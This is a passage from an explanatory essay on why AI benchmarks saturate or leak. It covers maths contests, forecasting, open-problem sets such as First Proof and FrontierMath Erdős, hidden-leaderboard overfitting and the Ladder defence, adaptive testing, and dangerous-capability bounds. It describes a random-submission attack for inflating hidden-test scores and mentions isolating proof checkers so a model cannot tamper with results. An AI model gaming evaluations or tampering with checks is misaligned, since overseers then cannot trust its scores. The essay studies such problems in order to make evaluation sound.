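or about 5.5 percentage points. The same model could easily have scored 85% or 95% on another set of equal difficulty. Reducing the error to one point would take 900 problems, or thirty years of AIMEs. MathArena runs each model four times on every problem, which evens out lucky attempts but doesn't add any problems. Programming contests are more productive. LiveCodeBench had collected 1,055 problems from the two years to April 2025.

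Examiners also set a contest's difficulty for people, so it doesn't rise as models improve. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, a new contest resets an item's exposure but doesn't change its difficulty. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME, and in January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped that contest and LiveCodeBench from its combined index. LiveBench has added harder tasks as well as newer questions, but its leading models still had nearly equal scores in the study of 60 benchmarks.

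MathArena has tried two ways round this. The first is to have people mark full proofs. Nearly all the models it first tested this way scored below 5% on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The second is to search many contests for the few questions that the best models fail. This is adversarial selection again, with all its biases, and the resulting Apex set has only 12 problems from the contests of 2025.

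Contests have one advantage for comparisons over time because many people sit the same paper. If the average student scores 40% one year and 50% the next, the second paper was probably easier, and a model's rise from 80% to 85% may not be progress. Adjusting for difficulty this way stops working once models get everything right in both years.

### Questions about the future

A forecasting question is about something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March. Nobody can leak the answer, because it doesn't exist yet. A program can write many such questions from regularly published figures, such as share prices or temperatures, and the next figure supplies the answer.

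A forecaster gives a probability *p*, and testers usually mark it with the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

These scores are very noisy. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one model gives it 80% and another 70%. The first model scores better on average, 0.16 against 0.17, but it scores worse whenever the event doesn't happen, which is one time in five. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 256 such questions. That figure assumes the questions are independent, but a single surprising election can decide dozens of them at once.

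The example also shows why nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. A model that gives the exact chance still scores 0.16, not zero. If the leading models all have similar scores, they may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or they may share a weakness.

Forecasting questions also take time to resolve. A six-month question put to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 can't be scored until March 2027, and OpenAI had already released a successor by November. Questions that resolve within a week avoid most of the delay, but they test only short-range prediction. Testers can instead ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended, but they then have to block or filter web searches, because almost any later page may reveal the answer.

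To compare models fairly with people, testers need both to answer on the same day, because each day's news makes the question a little easier. Testers also need to know whether the model saw prediction market prices, because a model that did may do little more than copy human forecasts. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model and estimated, using a simple projection, that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Other scores have risen fast since then, so the 2025 ranking may well be out of date.

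Some months are harder to predict than others, so people's answers can serve here too as a baseline for comparing scores from different months. Forecasting doesn't run out of questions, and models can't spoil the test by memorising them. But it takes a long time to tell two good models apart, and it measures judgement about uncertain events rather than the ability to solve a hard problem with a definite answer.

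### Solved but not yet published

Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it. In the meantime, the problem has a known answer that no model can have read. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) released ten such questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and nobody graded the results formally. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much people had helped the AI.

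*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Each contributor had to supply a problem with a full proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. The contributors tried the problems on several models under an arrangement that stopped the model companies from keeping the data. The organisers dropped two problems because the results followed quickly from existing papers. The models used in these trials solved none of the final ten problems. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to work on the ten without human help.

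Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions as they would papers submitted to a journal, without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. Three systems solved one of the problems by adapting a proof that its contributor had already published for a similar problem, so the problem was closer to a new instance of an existing family than to a new family. On another problem, about random processes, one system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human proof. The solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones, and experts take a long time to reject answers like that.

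The third round, in October, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. The set was therefore far too hard for that system and nearly too easy for the best one.

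ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. But with ten new problems in each round, a rise from seven to nine is only slightly more than one standard error. The rules had also changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, reports that the third round could give negative marks for wrong solutions, while a blank page or an admitted partial result got zero for correctness. It advises against combining the two rounds into a single success rate. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says it hasn't been running long enough to extrapolate from.

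Each round has only ten problems because the experts' time is limited. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate marks for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions. If they all worked full days, that was more than one expert day per solution, and grading each new system takes the same effort again. The organisers have twice allowed longer proofs, which makes room for harder problems but gives the referees more to read.

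A problem of this kind is also useful for only one round. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a new system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch. One of the passes was for a partial result, and an AI verifier judged the other nine. When the paper appeared in October, the human solutions had been public for four months. Its result isn't comparable with the seven problems that systems solved in June, when experts graded the answers and nobody could look them up.

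### How to check an answer that nobody knows

For an unsolved problem there is no answer key, but some answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. Nearly two centuries later a computer search found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224 and that Euler was therefore wrong, even without knowing how to find the numbers.

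FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of such cases. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, describes 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a program, called a verifier, that checks answers. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry, which a computer can test quickly. Others require a construction that works for every whole number. A program can't check infinitely many cases, so the model has to supply an algorithm, which the verifier runs on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing is strong evidence that the general solution is right, though not a proof.

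The verifiers take a lot of work to write and can be faulty. The collection had about 50 problems by September 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that Epoch AI had removed two problems in July because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. Some problems may also have no solution, because the object they ask for may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems, so the highest possible score might be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

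For this reason Epoch AI doesn't present the collection as a way to rank models by the percentage of problems they solve. Contributors rate how important a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough, so a solved problem is evidence that AI can produce results of that importance. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that the first problem solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper, in the lowest category. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported a second solution in the summer of 2026.

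Contributors also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician would need for an even chance of success. The guesses ranged from a week to ten years, and the mathematicians stressed that they might be no better than noise. Nobody can measure a human baseline for these problems because no human has solved them.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Most open problems require a proof rather than an object that a program can test. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, covers some of these. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

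This avoids some of the trouble with verifiers. A false conjecture is still a fair test item, because the model can disprove it. A few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms of mathematics. The organisers fix the statement in advance, and the checking program accepts only a proof of exactly that statement. The program runs separately from the model's computer, so the model can't tamper with the result. People still have to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly or review a translation. AI tools translated 18 of the 68, and Bloom reviewed those translations.

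Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra's full run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, but these don't count towards its score.

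| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved both of the problems behind its official score every time it tried, so that score wasn't a matter of luck. It also made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none. Only three problems fell clearly in between, solved on some attempts but not others, and testers learn the most about a model from problems like these. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

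Nobody could have picked out the easier problems beforehand. Mathematicians had worked on Problem 1 since 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. With *n* numbers, doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that other sets could improve on this only by some fixed factor, however large *n* was. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. The cheaper of its two solutions took 27 hours and came during the official run, but it didn't count because its cost of $405 was over the limit.

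A low score may also understate a model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, on distances between points. OpenAI's model produced an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the original could cite.

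*OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. It relies on review instead of formal proof, so it can credit partial progress. Seven systems tried all of the problems, and each answer received four reviews, for a total of 2,296. Partial credit makes the scores more informative when complete solutions are rare, but reviewers have to judge how much progress counts.

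### Solved for the first time only once

Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, later models can learn it, so Epoch AI removes solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for replacements, and OpenAI was the only buyer it listed.

Unsolved problems can be used up quickly, as the Erdős set shows. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of its 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, two months after the launch. Many of these solutions came in early October, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, reports second-hand that OpenAI papers of 24 November settled the sunflower conjecture, which is also in the set.

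When a model was trained after some solutions appeared, Epoch AI suggests leaving out the solved problems and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps leaked answers out of the comparison, but it also removes every problem that an older model solved. On the 51 conjectures still open in late October, Astra's official score would fall from 3% to zero, and every other model tested so far would also score zero. A new model that solved one of them would look better than Astra even if it couldn't have solved the two that Astra did. Test writers introduce the same bias when they keep only the questions that current models fail.

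An older model can still attempt a solved problem if its training ended before the solution came out and it has no internet access. That allows a fair comparison among models of the same period. But the set won't stay useful for long, because fewer of its problems are usable with each new generation of models.

The October release was itself a large test on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372. Of these, 63% were complete solutions and 27% settled special cases. The model's success rate was about 6% counting only complete solutions, or 9% counting every claimed result. OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026), so nobody else can give another model the same test.

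Checking was also incomplete. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Even a complete Lean proof may not confirm the argument in the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The Lean code apparently proves the result, but by a different argument from the paper's. Such a mismatch doesn't affect a test like FrontierMath Erdős, which fixes the statement to be proved and accepts only the code.

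Publicity also hides how often AI fails. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) argues that a fixed set of problems corrects this, since readers can see what share of them AI has solved. This is probably the strongest reason for building such sets, even if they last only a few months. Open problems also have a second use that is harder to replace, because a correct solution shows directly that AI can add to human knowledge, while a perfect score on questions with known answers only suggests it.

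It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof's 17 million lines of code within about a day. So a solution can be checked quickly even when the problem is among the hardest. But Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months, without a fixed budget or protocol that would make the result comparable with others.

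Many mathematicians object to this use of their problems altogether. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, published an open letter warning that AI companies which treat open problems as benchmarks may close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Unlike an exam question, an open problem may have been more valuable to mathematicians unsolved, because it gave them a reason to develop new ideas.

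### Tasks with no top score

Some tasks have better and worse results but no correct answer. On AlgoTune, models try to make numerical programs run faster. ALE-Bench uses problems from AtCoder's optimisation contests, such as planning routes or schedules, where finding the best possible solution is impractical. On PostTrainBench, an AI agent gets limited computing time to improve a small language model.

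A program can mark all three. On PostTrainBench, the versions trained by the small models' own developers averaged 51.1%, and Epoch AI says there's no reason for scores to stop there. But the PostTrainBench score is an average over ordinary benchmarks, so it can't go above 100%, and a small model will probably run out of capacity well before that.

Other tasks also have hidden limits. Suppose models are asked to speed up a program that takes ten seconds, one of which it needs just to read its data. No new code can make it run more than ten times as fast. Once several models reach a speed-up of 9.5, their scores will bunch together as they do on any saturated benchmark, but the testers may not know whether the models are near the limit or have all missed a much better method.

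Published solutions are a problem here too, because a later model can start from the best known program and add a small improvement. The score then goes up even if the model couldn't have found the main idea itself. Organisers can replace the tasks, but then they have to compare results across different tasks, which is hard because doubling the speed may be trivial on one task and a major discovery on another.

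The results also depend heavily on how much computation a tester uses. A model that tries 1,000 versions of a program will usually beat the same model with ten tries. This is also true of Erdős problems, though an accepted proof is at least clear on its own, while a speed-up of 1.8 can be interpreted only if the time limit, the hardware and the starting program are known. These tasks are perhaps the most durable of the outside sources for comparing two models under the same conditions, but they are much worse for measuring how capable a model is in general.

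### Borrowing human judges

When a program can't mark the work, testers can use contests that already have human judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges gave Google DeepMind's system 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. OpenAI claimed the same score for its model, but the markers were former medallists it had recruited. Both systems solved five of the six problems, so the contest couldn't show which was better. It also supplies only six new problems a year.

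The Olympiad has decades of practice in marking, and its solutions are either nearly complete or clearly not. Research papers are harder to judge consistently. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on about 23% of the submissions, and one committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. The acceptance or rejection of a single paper would therefore be weak evidence about the AI system that submitted it.

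Submitting many papers would reduce the noise but would soon burden reviewers. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. At an acceptance rate of about one in three, a tester would need roughly 90 papers to reduce the standard error to five percentage points. Most reviewers are volunteers, and few conferences would agree to review 90 papers for every new model.

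## How long can a limited stock of problems be made to last?

Organisers who can't easily replace their test items try to use each one many times. They usually keep the items hidden and publish only the scores. But each score reveals a little about the hidden items, and a developer who tests often can use this to raise later scores without improving the model or seeing the items.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 80% of all problems of a certain kind. On a hidden test with 500 such problems, each version's score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the versions make mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average. The developer keeps that version, makes 20 variants of it and tests again. Versions of one model share most of their mistakes, so each round would usually raise the score by less than this, but the small gains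 can add up.

### When the next model depends on the last score

The problem is much smaller if developers settle on all their models before they see any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start with a standard error bound for this case. Call the share of all such problems that a model would solve its true score. If *k* models take a test with *n* hidden items, the chance that any model's measured score is more than ε away from its true score is at most

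2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 10,000 items, a single model's score is within 1.4 points of the truth with 95% confidence. For 1,000 models at once, the margin is 2.3 points, and for a million it is 3.0. Testing more models widens the margin only slightly because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

This bound no longer holds when developers choose a model because of earlier scores on the same items. Blum and Hardt show how badly it can fail with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps every set that scores above 50%, and takes a majority vote among those sets on each question. The vote combines their slight advantages over chance. After 1,000 random submissions to a test with 10,000 questions, it would score about 57%, but it would still do no better than chance on other questions. The error can grow in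 proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions would roughly double it.

Few developers would submit random answers, but ordinary research can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who could test models on 10,000 hidden examples, each with 10,000 variables and a random label. Because the labels were random, no method could truly predict them more than half the time. The analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training and hidden data, and combined 500 of them into one model. That model appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the hidden data.

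### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to publish fewer scores. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as 2 points, and marks each submission privately. If the new score beats the published best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best. (The paper counts errors, so lower is better there.) Four submissions might go like this:

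| Submission | Score on the hidden items | Score to beat | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | None | 60% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.4% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 64% | 62% |

The developer can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse. On an ordinary leaderboard, the developer would have seen a rise of 1.2 points and might have kept a change that happened to suit these particular items. But real improvements can also go unnoticed, as may have happened with the fourth submission.

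After *t* submissions, the chance that the published best differs from the best true score by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) ln(4*t*/η) + 1)

In the proof, Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of published scores. Each rise is at least η, so the published score can rise only about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. That leaves relatively few histories, and they apply the bound for a fixed list to all the models that could appear in any of these histories. With the best choice of η, the error is at most of the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

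For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is at most about 16 points, far worse than the 2.3 points for a fixed list. But a million submissions would raise the limit only to about 19 points, while the attack with random answers would by then score nearly 100% on an ordinary leaderboard. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the limit is about 33 points, too loose to be useful. Most language model benchmarks in this field don't have many more than 1,000 items.

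The Ladder did much better in experiments than in this worst case. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin, at roughly one standard error of the difference between two submissions. When they attacked it on 4,000 hidden labels, the reported score stayed within the range they expected from chance. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that the contest needed it. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because developers who only check whether a new model scores well above their previous best are already following something close to the Ladder.

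*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee by adding randomness, which reduced the worst-case error from the order of 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that submits models under ten names could therefore require a test about ten times as large.

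### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only the best score so far, but the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues can answer many more questions about a model. When a developer asks for a model's score, a program compares the model's scores on a public set of examples and a hidden set of the same kind. If they differ by less than a threshold (say, 4 points plus some random noise), the program returns the public score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

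Developers who rarely overfit can therefore ask a huge number of questions. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false 63% result and gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy.

Both methods control what developers can learn from scores. In the Kaggle contests, participants could see the test questions but not the answers. Organisers of language model tests usually have to hide the questions too, because a developer who has them can pay experts to answer them.

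### Item banks and adaptive tests

Boards that set exams for people also worry that candidates will share questions with others. Many keep a large bank of questions whose difficulty they have measured in trials, and give different candidates different selections. They limit how often each question appears and retire questions that too many candidates have seen.

Some also adapt the exam to each candidate, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes. A computer starts with a rough estimate of the candidate's ability and chooses the item that gives the most information at that level. After each answer it updates the estimate and chooses again, until the standard error is small enough.

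A tester can use far fewer items by matching them to the model's ability. In the earlier stock of 1,000 items, the slope is 2 and the difficulties are normally distributed. If a model has an ability of 2, the tester needs 25 perfectly matched items, which the model solves half the time, to reach a standard error of 0.2. With items picked at random from the stock, the tester would need about 130 for the same precision, because most of them are too easy for that model.

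Testers can use the same statistics for AI models, but the security measures work much less well. A person usually sits an exam once or twice and remembers a few questions. An AI company receives the full text of every item a tester sends to its servers, can record all of it, and gets more items with each new model tested. If every test uses 50 random items from a bank of 1,000, the company will have received about 64% of the bank after 20 tests and 95% after 60. Testers can avoid this with downloadable models by running them on their own computers.

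Limits on how often an item appears also work badly for leading models. In the same stock, only 29 items are usable for a model with an ability of 3, and an adaptive test would choose these for every leading model. If no item may appear in more than 20% of tests, and all the tests are of such models, each test can include fewer than six of the 29 on average. Even if six items matched the model's ability perfectly, the standard error would still be about 0.4.

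### What adaptive testing saves

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive selection on successive versions of six models saved during training. On MMLU, a broad academic test, adaptive selection with a fiftieth of the items gave steadier results from one version to the next than random selection did, and better predicted results on a related test. With ten items per benchmark, its predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that gives every model the same items.

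The saving looks even larger in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Their system, ATLAS, used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. Its average error was 0.157 on an ability scale that runs from about −3 to 3. But when the researchers converted the results to percentage scores, the error was 2.0 points, and 100 random items did almost as well, with an error of 2.4. On a test of truthfulness, the random items gave slightly more accurate scores. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from the full benchmark being far larger than a rough score requires. An error of two points is also too large to separate leading models whose scores are that close.

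ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so that it doesn't always use the same ones. Even so, two models' tests typically had between 11% and 23% of their items in common. Two random samples of 41 items from 5,600 would share less than 1%.

For many purposes, the order of the models matters more than their exact scores. Balkır and colleagues developed a method that stops testing models once their order is clear and spends the remaining effort on close pairs. They collected results for 21 models on tasks such as summarising and translating, then tested the method on groups of four models that they had left out when measuring item difficulty. With 2% of the full testing budget, the rank correlation with the complete results was 0.75, which means about one pair in eight was in the wrong order if there were no ties. Random selection with the same budget gave a correlation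 0.13 lower. Of the comparisons that the method rated as high-confidence, 99% were correct. The lead researchers work for Trismik, which develops tools for testing models, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

The 2% doesn't include measuring the difficulty of the items, which requires running many models on the whole bank. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings outweigh this initial work after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. ATLAS used results from more than 3,000 models, and Hofmann and colleagues used 102. For a hidden test, measuring difficulty is also a security risk, because testers send every item to the companies whose models they run. They could avoid this by using only downloadable models, but these tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones. If none of them can solve an item, testers can't tell from the results how difficult it is for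 a stronger model.

Difficulty estimates also become less reliable as models change. Li and colleagues estimated the difficulty of items in ARC, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, using models released before May 2024. The average error was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by date. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on testing with fewer items. They report that random sampling can remain competitive after large gains in ability, and that telling similar models apart may require almost the full benchmark. Adaptive testing also gives models different items, so their results are harder to compare directly. These are serious drawbacks for ranking frontier models, which improve quickly and often have similar scores. The method seems better suited to following one model through training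 or sorting many weaker ones.

### Hidden sets in practice

Organisers of current tests mostly rely on dividing their items by who may see them. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can use the public set. ARC Prize uses a second set for its leaderboards and calls it semi-private because outside companies may have received the tasks when ARC Prize tested their models over the internet. It reserves the private set for the final scores in its Kaggle contest and has not shown it to any outside company. ARC Prize can't use the private set to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because that would mean sending the tasks to the developer.

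ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the three sets and expects a model's scores on them to differ by less than a point unless the model has overfitted. A much higher score on the public set therefore suggests overfitting. But if a model solves half of the 120 tasks in each set, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Testers can also ask companies to agree not to store the items or train on them, as the First Proof mathematicians did before their second round. Such an agreement protects the items only if the company complies, which testers usually can't check.

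A marker string helps detect whether a benchmark's files have leaked into training data. It is a long random code that organisers put in every file, as BIG-Bench's did. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, the files were probably in its training data. The marker doesn't help if someone copies a question without it.

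Rotation means replacing live test items with others from a hidden reserve, so that a leak spoils only part of the stock. Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of live items under independent control, with public procedures but secret items. That would let outsiders judge how the organisers write and check a test without weakening it. However, the study of 60 benchmarks included too few private ones to show whether secrecy makes tests last longer.

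Suppose organisers write 1,200 items, divide them into 12 sets and use a new set every three months, which is enough for three years even if every set leaks after use. If the best model can already solve 10% of the items when the organisers write them, and the frontier gains 2.2 units of ability a year as in the earlier example, all the items will be too easy after one year. Only the first four sets will be useful. The other eight will be too easy before they are used, even if none of their questions leak.

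The other methods in this section can slow down leaks and overfitting, but they also can't make an item hard again once a model is good enough to solve it. Organisers can write much harder items for the later sets, but then, as with new expert questions, they have to guess when those items will become useful.

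## What follows when nobody can write a problem that the best model fails?

Suppose writers have worked for months on a test, and the best model solves every sound problem they produce. The model may have the tested ability in general. It may have the ability only in the formats the writers tried, such as short problems that a program can mark. Or the writers may have lacked the time, money or expertise to write problems it would fail. The score is the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

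### Telling the explanations apart

A lack of resources is the easiest explanation to check, because someone can pay for more tests and see whether the model starts to fail. METR did roughly this in 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, METR's difficulty in May came at least partly from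 a lack of long tasks.

If the model's ability is limited to certain formats, it should fail when testers change the format or watch it do ordinary work. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So people can still find tasks that the models fail, including writing good tests, but they need human judges to mark the answers.

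OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the company's agents' success rate on ordinary internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A model with a time horizon of a week should do better than that if the tasks resemble METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work.

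Some of this difference was to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained enough for a newcomer to do, while a task inside a company often depends on knowledge of the project. The gap may not last, since OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months. But for now the figures are good evidence that success on easily marked tasks doesn't carry over fully to other work.

General ability is the hardest of the three to establish, because it includes tasks that nobody has tried. If a model solves all of 300 tasks drawn at random from some kind of work, testers can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such tasks, but they learn nothing about other kinds of work. A more convincing case would need several teams, working independently and with formats the developer hadn't seen, to find no failures, and the model's users to find none either.

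### When would ARC Prize say that AGI has arrived?

ARC Prize (2025) has proposed the rule that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize called a similar rule an "observational definition" and added that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find a problem that people can do and AI can't.

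That last part is much easier to defend, because one fair problem that people solve and a model reliably fails is enough to show that the model lacks some human ability. But if people look for such a problem and don't find one, they may not have looked in the right place or for long enough. The rule doesn't specify how long they have to search.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a saturated benchmark wouldn't be proof of AGI. It kept to this in September 2026, when it declined to call Astra an AGI. That is consistent with the rule, which requires the gap to close for all tasks, not just one set of games. It also shows that even ARC Prize doesn't take one saturated test to mean that people have run out of problems the best model fails.

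The rule also leaves open which people count. On ARC-AGI-2, the average participant scored only 60%, so a model that scored 70% would beat the average participant and still fail tasks that some people can do. This will matter more if the next test covers open-ended innovation, as ARC Prize has suggested, because many people would probably fail that too.

A more serious objection is that such tests leave out some kinds of task. ARC Prize has sometimes limited its rule to quantifiable problems, which test-makers naturally prefer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalise mistakes heavily or require careful use of a limited resource. ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few actions, but a program scores it too, and players don't have to negotiate with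 a colleague or win a customer's trust.

A model could solve every puzzle that anyone can mark and still run a school badly. Under the quantifiable version of the rule, people might declare that AGI had arrived because they had no quick way to record the failure. A school's results can be measured too, but a fair comparison would take several years and many schools, so the declaration could come long before the results.

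### Upper and lower bounds

Safety decisions often depend less on a model's general intelligence than on whether it can do one particular dangerous thing. Several AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance at hacking or doing AI research without help. To show that a model is below that level, a company needs evidence that puts an upper bound on the model's ability.

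The test items a model fails can put an upper bound on its ability. If a model can't break into a poorly defended practice network, it probably can't break into a bank. If it breaks into every practice network the testers have, they have only a lower bound on its ability and can't tell whether it could break into the bank. A safety test that a model completes is therefore no longer evidence that the model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

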